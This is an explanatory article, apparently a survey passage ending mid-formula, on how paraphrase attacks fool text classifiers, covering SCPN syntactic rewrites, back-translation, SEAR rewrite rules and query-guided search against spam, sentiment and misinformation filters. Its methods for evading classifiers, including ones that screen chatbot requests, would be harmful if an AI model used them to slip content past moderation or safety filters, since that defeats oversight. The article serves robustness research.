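# Structural and Semantic Invariance of Text Classifiers under Paraphrase Attacks

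## What do structural and semantic invariance mean for a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters, programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative, and programs that screen requests to a chatbot for danger. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, group the task with recognising a face, sorting mail and grading homework.

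People can say the same thing in many ways, and a classifier should give all of them the same label. Researchers test this by rewriting a text without changing its meaning or correct label, then checking whether the prediction changes. A paraphrase attack is a search for rewrites that do change the prediction. Spammers can use such rewrites to get past a filter. They are also evidence that the classifier's output depends on something other than the text's meaning, sometimes only its grammar.

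Most classifiers compute a score for each label and output the label with the highest score. O'Connor (2024), in *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*, describes the simplest design, the bag-of-words model. It stores a weight for every pair of word and label, and scores each label by adding up the weights of the words in a document, regardless of their order. Newer classifiers use a neural network to turn the text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and do similar arithmetic on that list. With only two labels, one score and a threshold are enough. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, write the score as s(x) = w·e(x) + b, where e(x) is the embedding of text x, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The classifier predicts one label if s(x) is zero or more and the other if it is below zero. A rewrite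 changes the prediction when its score is on the other side of zero from the original text's score.

Almost any rewording changes the score a little, and most of these changes don't affect the label, but some are very large. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, studied MedGemma-4B, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For one image, the question "Is there pleural effusion?" scored 8.75, a confident yes, while "Is pleural fluid present?" scored −0.625, a weak no. If the second score had been 0.5, the model would have answered yes both times, and comparing only the answers would not have revealed the change in score.

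### Syntax, truth conditions and paraphrase

Syntax is the order of the words in a sentence and the grammatical construction that combines them. The truth conditions of a sentence are the circumstances in which it would be true. "The bank sued the regulator" and "The regulator was sued by the bank" differ in syntax but have the same truth conditions, since there are no circumstances in which one is true and the other false. "The regulator sued the bank" has the same words as the first sentence but describes a different lawsuit.

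Strictly speaking, two sentences are paraphrases if they mean exactly the same thing, but linguists usually accept a looser standard. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, accept "their buses seat 40 students" and "their buses cram in 40 students" as paraphrases, although the second implies a complaint. They sort paraphrases into 25 kinds of rewrite. One is switching between active and passive voice, which they consider often the strictest in preserving meaning. This is a syntactic change because it alters the construction but keeps the content words. Substituting a synonym, such as "bought" for "acquired", is a lexical change because it alters only the vocabulary.

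When Bhagat and Hovy labelled samples from two collections of paraphrases, synonym substitution made up 37% of the changes in one and 19% in the other. Change of voice made up 1% in each. The samples were small (60 sentence pairs in all), but the gap between synonym substitution and change of voice is wide enough to suggest that naturally occurring paraphrases mostly test how a classifier handles changes in vocabulary. Testing how it handles changes in syntax requires rewrites made for that purpose. The definitions below take "same meaning" as given, although how far a rewrite can drift before its meaning changes is disputed.

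### Invariance and sensitivity

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier assigns to text x. Every claim of invariance then has one form:

f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in a stated set of rewrites of x.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of invariance, f(x) = f(T(x)), where T is any transformation that preserves meaning. The meaning of an invariance claim depends on the set of rewrites it covers, and two sets matter most.

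For structural invariance, the set contains the texts that keep the content words of x but change their order or the grammatical construction. For semantic invariance, it contains every text with the same meaning as x, whatever its words and grammar. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's confidence, arguing that it should depend only on which class of equivalent texts the input belongs to.

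The structural and semantic sets partly overlap. The passive sentence about the bank belongs to both. A version that replaces a word with a synonym belongs only to the semantic set, and "The regulator sued the bank" belongs only to the structural set.

Semantic sensitivity is the opposite requirement. Let O(x) be the correct label of x. A classifier f is semantically sensitive if f(x′) ≠ f(x) whenever a change of meaning from x to x′ makes O(x′) ≠ O(x).

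A sentence's structure and meaning can each stay the same or change, which gives four cases. In the table, the original sentence is "The bank sued the regulator". The classifier has to decide whether the label "the bank is the claimant" applies, meaning that the bank brought the lawsuit.

| | Meaning kept | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Structure kept | "The bank sued the watchdog." The prediction should stay. | "The bank advised the regulator." The prediction should change. |
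| Structure changed | "The regulator was sued by the bank." The prediction should stay. | "The regulator sued the bank." The prediction should change. |

Word order counts as structure, so the last sentence is in the bottom row even though its grammatical tree looks just like the original's.

The right-hand column needs a qualification, because whether a change of meaning should change the prediction depends on the label. "The bank sued the regulator in May" adds to the meaning but leaves the bank as claimant, so the prediction should stay the same. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) includes variants of the question "What is the official language of France?". One keeps the meaning ("Which language holds official status in France?"), another asks about the national currency of France, and a third asks about the longest river in South America. A classifier that detects questions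 about France should give only the river question a different label, while one that detects questions about languages should give the currency question a different label too.

A classifier can fail in either column, and the two failures have names. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, start from a text that the classifier labels correctly and an edited version of it. The error is fickle if the prediction changes although the correct label has not: f(x′) ≠ f(x) while O(x′) = O(x). It is obstinate if the prediction stays although the correct label has changed: f(x′) = f(x) while O(x′) ≠ O(x). Fickle errors belong to the left-hand column of the table, and obstinate errors to the right. (Adding "in May" to the sentence and getting a new prediction would also be fickle, since the label survives.)

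In one example from Chen and colleagues, a classifier that detects duplicate questions correctly matched "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" with a second question about the main difference between digital and analog, with 92.2% confidence. When they replaced "digital" with "digitized" in the first question, the classifier made a fickle error, labeling the pair non-duplicate with 92.3% confidence. When they replaced "difference" with "sameness", it made an obstinate error, still labeling the pair duplicate with 97.6% confidence, higher than for the original pair.

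Older papers use other names for these two kinds of failure. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call them sensitivity-based and invariance-based in image classifiers, and show that fixing the first can worsen the second. If there are only two labels and the classifier labels the original text correctly, every mistake on an edited text is either fickle or obstinate. With three or more labels, the correct label and the prediction can also both change, but to different labels.

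### The bank and the regulator

Two crude classifiers show why we shouldn't ask for as much invariance as possible. One counts content words and ignores "the", "was" and "by". The other treats the first noun as the claimant. In the table, we add a fourth sentence to the three above and assume that the word counter's weights happen to favour "yes" for these words.

| Sentence | Is the bank the claimant? | Word counter | First-noun rule |
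|---|---|---|---|
| The bank sued the regulator. | yes | yes | yes |
| The regulator was sued by the bank. | yes | yes | no |
| The regulator sued the bank. | no | yes | no |
| The bank was sued by the regulator. | no | yes | yes |

All four sentences contain "bank", "sued" and "regulator" once each. The word counter therefore gives them the same score whatever its weights are, and training cannot make it separate the first sentence from the third. It has complete structural invariance but classifies only two of the four sentences correctly. Letting it count "was" and "by" does not make it more accurate. The two active sentences still share one score and the two passive sentences share another, and each pair contains one "yes" and one "no", so the counter still gets two out of four right. It also becomes less stable, because a switch from active to passive can now move the score across the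 threshold.

The first-noun rule separates the first sentence from the third but fails on the passive. Between the first and second sentences, its prediction changes although the correct label does not, which is a fickle error. Between the first and fourth, its prediction stays the same although the correct label changes, which is an obstinate error. The rule also labels two of the four sentences correctly.

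To get all four right, a rule has to check whether the verb is active or passive, then take the noun before an active verb or the noun after "by". So the rule has to use the construction to produce an output that doesn't depend on it. Full structural invariance is the wrong goal for any label that depends on who did what to whom. A more sensible, narrower requirement is that a change in structure should change the prediction if and only if it changes the correct label.

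Semantic invariance is a better goal, but it is not sufficient either. A classifier that outputs "yes" for every text is useless, yet it satisfies semantic invariance perfectly because f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of texts. Sadanandan and Behzadan encountered this problem when they trained MedGemma-4B only to give matching outputs for paraphrased questions. The model ended up answering "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance, so they had to add a second training term that rewarded correct answers.

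So it makes sense to measure the two properties separately, as *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does for models that score how well a caption fits an image. Its invariance error is the average change in the score when a paraphrase replaces the original caption. Its measure of sensitivity is the average drop in the score when a caption with a wrong object, colour or number replaces the original. A model that gives every caption the same score would get zero on both measures, which is ideal for invariance error but means the model does not distinguish correct captions from wrong ones.

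*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes failure as a mismatch between the changes a classifier ignores and the changes that are irrelevant to the task. The two match in its geometric example, where the data are points on two concentric spheres and the label depends only on which sphere a point is on. A classifier that measures the distance from the centre, with its threshold halfway between the two radii, responds only to changes in radius and ignores changes in direction, which never affect the label. Such a match is difficult to achieve for text, mainly because texts have no known coordinate equivalent to the radius.

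### Robustness borrowed from images

Research on attacks against classifiers developed around images. A classifier f is robust at an image x, represented as a list of numbers, if f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ within a small distance ε of x. This definition suits images because an imperceptible change to the pixels cannot turn a cat into a dog. Much work on language applied the same definition to word embeddings. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) argue in *The King is Naked* that it is much too narrow for language.

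Part of their objection is that language is discrete. The region within distance ε of a word's embedding contains infinitely many points, and nearly all of them correspond to no word. A classifier might handle every real word in the region correctly and still fail the test because of a point that isn't a word. Counting only the points that are words fixes this, but the test then covers only the replacement or deletion of single words. A classifier that passes it for "the movie was good" will also handle "the film was nice", but may still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller", which shares no word with the original.

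I think their other objection is the most damaging to the borrowed definition, because it concerns what the definition requires even when everything works.

Embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, as "good" and "bad" often do. A definition that requires the same prediction everywhere near "good" may therefore require the same prediction for "bad". A classifier that satisfied this requirement would make obstinate errors, keeping its prediction when the meaning changes.

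La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose a definition of semantic robustness that relies on an oracle, an idealised judge that labels every relevant text correctly and rejects irrelevant ones, such as a recipe among film reviews. A linguistic rule turns a text into a set of new texts that the oracle accepts. The rule can be a paraphrase or a negation, which turns "the movie was good" into "it is false that the movie is good" and reverses the correct label. If p is the classifier's performance on the original text and p′ its performance on the new texts, the classifier is semantically robust to the rule when the average of p′ is at least p − τ, for some small tolerance τ.

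The test therefore requires the classifier to remain correct, whereas the older definition required its prediction to remain unchanged. For a text that the classifier gets right, these requirements are nearly equivalent if the rule preserves the label, but opposite if the rule reverses it. A classifier that always outputs "positive" passes the old test on every text but fails the new one on negated positive reviews.

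They also trained small neural networks of four designs on film reviews, and all four reached about 90% accuracy on ordinary test sentences. On template-built sentences with a simple negation, their average accuracies fell to between 40% and 48%, which is worse than chance. Training for robustness in the image sense did not reliably help. It cut one design's accuracy on reviews of mixed sentiment from 47% to below 30%, and raised another's accuracy on negation from 38% to between 47% and 50%, or roughly chance. BERT, a larger language model pretrained on a large amount of text, also had 90% accuracy on the ordinary sentences, but it scored 79% on negation.

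The exact figures warrant some caution. One template has the form "This thriller movie is not very bad", with "positive" as the correct label, and plenty of readers would hesitate to call that positive. The networks were also tiny by current standards. The argument about definitions does not depend on either point. Its drawback is that no oracle exists, so experimenters have to use templates whose labels they know in advance, or human judges, instead.

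### Flip rate and broken rate

Two papers can test the same classifier on the same rewrites and report very different numbers, because there are two natural ways to count failures. The flip rate is the share of individual rewrites that change the prediction. The broken rate is the share of correctly classified originals for which at least one of several rewrites gets a wrong label. The term "broken" comes from *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018), which tried to rewrite each sentence in ten grammatical forms drawn at random for that sentence.

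Suppose each correctly labelled sentence is rewritten ten times, and each rewrite independently has a 5% chance of flipping the prediction. The chance that none of the ten flips it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, so at least one rewrite flips the prediction for about 40% of the original sentences. With fifty rewrites per sentence, that figure would rise to 92% for the same classifier.

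In practice, rewrites of the same sentence are unlikely to flip independently, since a sentence whose score is close to the threshold will tend to flip under many of them. With ten rewrites per original and a flip rate of 5%, the share of originals broken can range from 5%, if every rewrite of the same few sentences flips, to 50%, if no sentence flips more than once. The broken rate therefore means little without the number of rewrites per original. It is the more useful measure for an attacker who can try ten versions and send the one that works, while the flip rate is closer to what an ordinary user who phrases a request once would experience.

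Terminology varies across papers. *PSF-Med* (2026), a benchmark of paraphrased questions about medical images, defines "flip rate" as the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the answer. This is close to a broken rate, but it includes questions the model got wrong before paraphrasing. Sadanandan and Behzadan distinguish a question-level rate from a pair-level rate. If one of four paraphrases flips the answer, the question counts as 100% at the question level and 25% at the pair level.

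A third number, the change in average accuracy, can hide the other two, because rewrites that turn right answers into wrong ones can be offset by rewrites that do the reverse. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 language models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points, yet for some models, up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained answers with conflicting grades. A small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, had an accuracy of 16.9% both on the original questions and when the researchers took the most common result across each set of paraphrases, but the two results differed for 23% of the questions.

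## How did the first attack by syntactic paraphrase work?

Before 2018, researchers who wanted to test a classifier on unfamiliar grammar usually had to write the sentences themselves or program a rule for each construction. Iyyer and colleagues automated this by training a neural network to paraphrase any sentence to fit a description of a grammatical form. They called it a syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) and used it to attack two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for pairs of short sentences.

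### Training data from back-translation

A network like this needs millions of paraphrases to learn from, and no public collection of whole-sentence paraphrases was large enough. Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *ParaNMT-50M*, made one by back-translation. They started with a huge set of Czech sentences, many of them film subtitles, that already had English translations. They used a translation program to translate the Czech into English again, then paired each new English sentence with the existing one. One pair is "it was good in spite of the taste" and "despite the flavor, it felt good", which differ in both wording and phrase order. The process took more than 10,000 hours of GPU time and produced over 50 million pairs.

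The choice of Czech mattered little, since French and German had worked about as well in earlier tests. Using subtitles mattered more, because their sentences are short, which makes them easier for the program to translate, and vary more in grammar than those in the proceedings of the European Parliament, another source that Wieting and Gimpel considered.

Many of the pairs are poor paraphrases. Wieting and Gimpel divided the collection into five bands by an automatic similarity score, and two experts rated 100 pairs from each band. In the top band, 86 pairs had the same meaning apart from unimportant details, compared with two in the bottom band. Wieting and Gimpel estimate that about 30 million of the pairs are strong paraphrases. Iyyer and colleagues trained on this collection, so some of the loose rewriting in their results may come from the data.

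Iyyer and colleagues also needed to know the grammatical form of each sentence. Nobody could label 50 million pairs by hand, so they used a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical tree. For each pair of sentences s₁ and s₂, the parser supplied p₂, the tree of s₂, and SCPN learned to produce s₂ from s₁ and p₂. They also trained it on each pair in reverse. Translation had already changed the grammar of many sentences by accident, and the parser's trees identified the resulting forms for the network.

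### From a template to a sentence

Written on one line, the parse tree of "She drove home." is (S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.)). S stands for the sentence, NP for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase, while PRP, VBD and NN mark a pronoun, a past-tense verb and a noun. Choosing a complete tree for every rewrite would be a lot of work, so Iyyer and colleagues let the user supply only the top two levels, called a parse template. For this sentence, the template is a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. Another template puts a prepositional phrase and a comma before the noun phrase.

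Templates describe grammar only coarsely. "The bank sued the regulator" and "The regulator was sued by the bank" have the same template, a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, so the attack could not specify the passive voice. It could control which phrase opened the paraphrase, whether there were one or two main clauses, and whether the result was a statement or a question.

In early trials, SCPN did badly when given a template instead of a full tree. It often produced short, formulaic sentences that lost the original meaning, apparently because it relied on the full tree to set sentence length and clause order. Iyyer and colleagues solved this by adding a second network with the same design, which takes the original sentence's tree and the chosen template and produces a full tree that fits the template. SCPN then generates the paraphrase from the original sentence and the new tree.

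SCPN writes one word at a time. Before each word it updates a list of numbers, h, as follows:

h_t = LSTM([w_{t−1}; a_t; z_t])

An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Here w_{t−1} is the embedding of the previous word, a_t is a weighted average of the encoded original sentence, and z_t is a weighted average of the encoded tree. The weights change at every step, so SCPN can use the part of the tree that corresponds to the next word. When Iyyer and colleagues trained a version without z_t, 38.6% of its outputs had the same template as the input, and it mostly made small changes to vocabulary.

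The second network's trees matched the requested template 99.9% of the time, but only 51.6% of the finished sentences had exactly the right template. That figure rose to 64.5% when SCPN received the true tree of a known paraphrase. The measure is strict, because one misplaced phrase counts as a miss. Still, we can't safely attribute a wrong prediction to a grammatical form just because the attacker requested that form.

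### Filtering out bad paraphrases

Iyyer and colleagues used the twenty most frequent templates in the training data for the attack. A template that doesn't suit a sentence can produce a strange paraphrase. In one demonstration, the original was "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes". One template produced "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief", which is fairly close. A question template produced "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?", and a third produced "look at the time the thief comes". Iyyer and colleagues mark only the last as a failure, but the question also changes the meaning.

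Two filters removed the worst outputs. The first required an n-gram (a run of consecutive words) overlap of at least 0.5 with the original. The second required a score of at least 0.7 from a reference similarity model that Wieting and Gimpel had trained on their paraphrase collection.

That model averages the embeddings of a sentence's words and three-letter sequences, so their order doesn't affect the result. "The bank sued the regulator" and "The regulator sued the bank" would therefore get almost identical embeddings, and the overlap filter would offer only partial protection against such swaps. Paraphrasing programs do make these mistakes. *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations* (Huang, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a later program, SynPG, which rewrote "The dog chased the cat on the street" as "The dog was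 chased by the cat on the street".

Iyyer and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 100 of the filtered paraphrases, all from cases where the template had changed. The workers rated 62.3% as grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% as ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% as not paraphrases at all. For ordinary back-translation, the figures were 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%. Controlling the grammar lowered quality only slightly, but nearly a fifth of the rewrites that passed both filters had the wrong meaning.

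### The attack and its results

The film reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), whose sentences are often long and complicated. The classifier had to label each sentence positive or negative. The other dataset, SICK, contains pairs of short, simple sentences, and the classifier had to decide how they were related, for example whether the first entails the second. The attack rewrote only the first sentence of each SICK pair.

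Both classifiers were two-way LSTMs, which read a sentence from left to right and from right to left. On ordinary test sentences, the SST classifier was 83.1% accurate and the SICK classifier 82.1%.

For each sentence, SCPN generated paraphrases using ten of the twenty templates, chosen at random, without any information from the classifier. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) call this kind of attack "blind" in *OpenAttack*, a toolkit for comparing attacks. Many other attacks use the classifier's output to choose a rewrite, and would probably have found more failures.

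The baseline was back-translation, which translated each sentence from English into Czech and back and kept the translation program's ten most probable outputs. These outputs mostly changed words. In one successful attack on a review, "far more pleasurable" became "much more enjoyable", along with a few similar changes. The template stayed the same in 28.7% of back-translated sentences.

The table gives the broken rates before and after Iyyer and colleagues retrained the classifiers on paraphrases, and the share of successful rewrites that human judges said kept their label.

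| Task | Source of rewrites | Broken rate | Label kept | Broken rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

SCPN broke about twice as many film reviews as back-translation did, and about two-thirds more of the SICK examples. But it also changes some words, as when it turned "the excellent burglar" into "a great thief", so this gap doesn't show that changes of grammar are that much more damaging than changes of vocabulary. Part of SCPN's advantage may also be variety, because a broken rate rises with the number of substantially different attempts. Ten templates give ten quite different sentences, while the ten most probable outputs of a translation program tend to resemble one another. Iyyer and colleagues tried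 a method for making the translations more varied, but workers rated 49% of its outputs as not paraphrases.

The study doesn't report a flip rate. If every sentence had ten rewrites and they succeeded independently, a broken rate of 41.8% would mean a flip rate of about 5.3% among correctly classified originals. The flip rate would be higher if the successes clustered on the same sentences.

### Did the rewrites keep their meaning?

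In the clearest published example, SCPN rewrote the review "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Apart from "a" becoming "the", the two sentences contain the same words, so a bag-of-words model would have given them almost the same score. The attacked classifier labelled the original correctly but the rewrite incorrectly.

Another example is much less convincing. The original describes a film as "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style". The rewrite begins "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style", which drops "moody" and "heartbreaking" and refers to the film as "he". It also weakens "entirely convincing" to "convincing". Most readers would probably still call the review positive, so the classifier's new answer is wrong. But the missing praise may have caused the error, rather than the new grammar.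 A third example has a similar problem, because it changes "very creatively constructed" characters to ones that are merely "built". These are the only three SCPN attacks on film reviews in the paper's table of examples, and only one of them changes just the syntax.

To check the labels, Iyyer and colleagues drew 100 successful rewrites at random for each method and task and asked three workers to label each one. On film reviews, 77.1% of the workers' judgements on SCPN's rewrites agreed with the original label, against 68.1% for back-translation. On SICK, agreement was 77.7% for SCPN and 81.0% for back-translation. With only 100 rewrites in each group, chance can easily move these figures by several points. If we count each rewrite once, the standard error of the nine-point gap on film reviews is about six points.

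We can discount the broken rates by multiplying them by these figures. On film reviews, SCPN's rate becomes about 32% (41.8% × 0.771) and back-translation's about 14% (20.2% × 0.681). On SICK, the same calculation gives about 26% for SCPN and 17% for back-translation, so SCPN's rate remains higher on both tasks.

The discount is rough because the workers judged individual rewrites, while the broken rate counts originals, and one original may have several successful rewrites. If three rewrites of a sentence fool the classifier and each independently has a 77% chance of keeping its label, the chance that at least one is a valid adversarial example is about 99%, so multiplying by 0.77 lowers the rate too much.

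Workers also disagree with official labels on unaltered text. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested trained crowd workers on unaltered sentences from SST-2, a version of the same film-review task, and found that individual workers matched 89.2% of the labels. Disagreement of this kind probably explains some of the missing 23% in the 2018 check. But a rewrite can keep its label and still lose part of its meaning, like the review that lost "heartbreaking", so the discounted rate would be lower if we required the full meaning to survive. About a third of film reviews is a reasonable estimate from this evidence, but not a precise one.

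### Retraining on paraphrases

Iyyer and colleagues then used SCPN to paraphrase the training sentences, added the results to the training data and retrained the classifiers. The broken rate fell from 41.8% to 31.4% on film reviews and from 33.8% to 19.8% on SICK. Accuracy on the original test sentences hardly changed, going from 83.1% to 83.0% on film reviews and from 82.1% to 82.7% on SICK. Retraining on back-translated sentences also helped on SICK, but on film reviews it barely changed the broken rate and lowered accuracy to 82.3%.

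This is a good result for such a simple method, but the test was easy. The training paraphrases and the attack used the same templates, a limitation that Iyyer and colleagues point out. Both also came from the same network, SCPN, so the classifiers may have learned to handle its typical phrasing without becoming much more stable in general. The experiment also didn't measure semantic sensitivity. A classifier that had learned to rely less on word order could have scored better against the attack while getting worse at telling who sued whom.

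Later, in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, Huang and Chang (2021) retrained classifiers on paraphrases from a different program, SynPG, and then attacked them with SCPN. On film reviews, retraining cut the broken rate from 46.7% to 39.6%, but accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.9%. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test a year later, SynPG's paraphrases lowered the broken rate only from 38.8% to 38.5%, and paraphrases from their own program lowered it to 36.7%. The gains were larger on two other tasks, both of which involve comparing sentences. For film reviews at least, most of the benefit in the 2018 study may have depended on training with paraphrases from the same program used in the attack. Later training methods were designed to improve on these results.

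### Beyond LSTMs

The 2018 study is strong evidence that two LSTM classifiers with respectable accuracy lacked structural invariance. The sentence about the suffering child proves that such failures exist, and the broken rates show that they were common. The cause is harder to identify. Both datasets were small, and the classifiers started with no outside knowledge except pretrained word embeddings. They had to learn English sentence structure from the training examples alone. BERT and later models first train on large amounts of running text, which contains far more constructions, so there was good reason to expect them to do better.

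Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues released their code and trained models, which let other researchers run the attack on newer classifiers. In the raw results, these classifiers were not clearly harder to fool. In the two retraining experiments above, classifiers with about 92% accuracy on film reviews had broken rates of 46.7% and 38.8% before any retraining, with only five rewrites per sentence instead of ten. Zeng and colleagues recorded a success rate of 68% against BERT, and Wang and colleagues recorded an average of 65% against three classifiers built on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa.

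These numbers are hard to compare with the original ones because the quality of the rewrites may differ. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, a separate model gave SCPN's rewrites an average similarity to the originals of only 0.56, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for six attacks that replace individual words. When Wang and colleagues applied strict checks to their rewrites, including that at least four of five workers agree on a label and that it match the original, the success rate fell from 65% to 7%. This drop overstates how many rewrites were invalid, since the checks also discarded any that failed to fool all three classifiers, but it suggests that much of the raw success came from invalid rewrites.

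*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) compares an older classifier, a two-way LSTM, with a newer one, BERT, on five tasks in detecting misinformation. SCPN succeeded on 38% to 92% of texts against BERT and 55% to 94% against the LSTM. BERT did clearly better on two tasks, clearly worse on one and about the same on the others. However, the rewrites had similarity scores of only 0.08 to 0.39, while a word-replacement attack on the same tasks scored 0.41 to 0.73. Some of the texts are whole news articles, which a network trained on short sentences has little chance of paraphrasing. In many of the "successes", the classifier must have changed its answer because the rewrite had changed the text's meaning.

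Larger models are not automatically safer, either. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) found that attacks on Gemma, a newer and larger language model, were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. But they concentrated on attacks that replace characters or words, so their result is weak evidence about syntactic attacks. To find out whether newer classifiers handle unfamiliar grammar better than the LSTMs of 2018, researchers would need to test both on the same paraphrases, after people had confirmed that the original labels still applied.

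## How do attackers search for a paraphrase that changes the prediction?

The SCPN attack did not use the classifier's responses to guide its search, but most other attacks do. The attacker generates candidate rewrites, discards any that fail automatic tests of meaning and fluency, and submits the rest to the classifier. If none of them changes the prediction, the attacker keeps the ones that came closest to changing it and edits them again.

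Attackers usually judge how close a rewrite is to changing the prediction by the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, written p(x) for text x. The attacker looks for a rewrite x′ that makes the drop, V(x, x′) = p(x) − p(x′), as large as possible. Suppose a classifier gives a favourable film review a 95% probability of being positive. One rewrite lowers this to 93% and another to 70%. Neither changes the prediction, but the attacker can discard the 93% version and keep editing the other. With two labels, the prediction flips once the probability falls below 50%. Further edits to the best candidate may never flip the prediction, so some attacks keep several candidates at each stage, which is known as beam search.

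### Scores, labels and query limits

An attacker with a copy of the classifier can use its internal weights to calculate which words most affect the prediction. More often, the attacker can only send texts and read the output. If the output includes a probability, the attacker can measure the effect of every edit. If the output is only a label, every failed rewrite returns the same result, and the attacker needs some other way to choose between them.

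Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, gave their attack, TREPAT, access to the classifier's probabilities, although a social media user would normally learn only whether the platform had accepted a post. They did this so that companies could use the program to test their filters but outsiders could not use it directly against those filters. They limited it to 50 queries per text because they estimate that platforms let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day.

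A limit on the number of queries to the classifier can disable an attack that works well without one. BERT-ATTACK, which replaces individual words, starts by removing words one at a time to find which removals affect the prediction most, and each removal takes a query. The news articles in the test averaged 709 words. BERT-ATTACK ran out of queries on every article, and its success rate was zero.

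### Rewrite rules that work on many texts

The attack in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) needs only labels. The program back-translates a sentence through Portuguese and French to get a list of paraphrases, then tries them in order of similarity until the label changes. It measures similarity as

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)),

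where P(x′|x) is the probability that the round trip turns x into x′, and P(x|x) is the probability that it returns the original sentence. The division is necessary because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability among them, which makes each one look unlikely. Ribeiro and colleagues used crowd workers' judgements to set the minimum score, which came out at 0.0008. A rewrite can therefore be up to 1,250 times less probable than the original and still pass.

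One test of the program used film-review sentences that a classifier had labelled correctly. In 26% of comparisons, the program found a rewrite that changed the label and that other people judged equivalent to the original. Crowd workers with ten attempts each succeeded in 25%. When people chose the best of the program's top five candidates, the success rate rose to 33%.

The program then turns successful rewrites into general search-and-replace rules, which Ribeiro and colleagues call semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs). For example, if changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" changes a model's prediction, the candidate rules include "replace *what* with *which*" and "replace *what* with *which* before a noun". The program rejects the broader rule because it would also produce "Which is he doing?". A rule has to preserve the meaning in at least 90% of its uses,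 according to the similarity score. From the rules that pass, the program selects a set that changes the model's prediction on as many different sentences as possible.

One target was fastText, a simple sentiment classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Replacing "movie" with "film" made 2% of its correct predictions wrong, and replacing "film" with "movie" made 1% wrong. For example, the prediction for "Excellent film" changed from positive to negative when the phrase became "Excellent movie". Replacing "is" with "was" had the largest effect of the published examples, at 4%. Strictly, this changes the meaning, though rarely the sentiment. All these percentages are calculated over every correctly classified review, including those that don't contain the replaced word, so the rate among reviews that do must be higher.

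Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with training in machine learning or language processing to write their own rules and to vet the program's. Sets of up to ten of the program's vetted rules changed 10.9% of the sentiment classifier's correct predictions, compared with 3.3% for the experts' own rules. For a model that answers questions about pictures, the figures were 14.2% and 3.0%. An attacker who knows a good rule can apply it to a new text without querying the model.

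SEARs mostly test lexical changes and contractions, such as "what is" to "what's". Ribeiro and colleagues point out that translation-based paraphrasers tend to keep the sentence structure. The crowd workers made larger changes. One turned "Also great directing and photography" into "Photography and directing were on point", which changes both the order and the words. On film reviews, the workers' successful rewrites differed from the originals by an average of 43 characters, compared with 9 for the program's.

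### Scoring meaning and misclassification together

An attacker who tries only to lower the classifier's score will tend to find rewrites that change the meaning, because the easiest way to get a positive review classified as negative is to rewrite it as a negative review. Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *R&R* that earlier attacks had a version of this problem: they chose each edit for its power to mislead the classifier, which made the rewrites less fluent and less similar to the original.

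Xu and colleagues' own attack, Rewrite and Rollback, gives each candidate a score that combines fluency, similarity to the original and progress towards a misclassification. It rewrites three words at a time, uses the score to decide whether to accept each change, and can roll back earlier edits. The attack can therefore keep an edit that makes the text more natural, even if the edit doesn't yet affect the prediction. They tested it on five datasets and three classifiers. They class it with word-level attacks, which fits because a series of three-word edits can replace most of a sentence's vocabulary but is poorly suited to moving a clause from the end to the beginning.

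Rewrite and Rollback has to search afresh for every text. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, moved most of the search into a training stage. They started with an ordinary paraphrasing model and trained it by reinforcement learning: the model produces a paraphrase, a formula assigns it a reward, and training makes paraphrases with high rewards more likely. The reward is

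r(x, x′) = max(0, min(α, η · δ · V(x, x′))),

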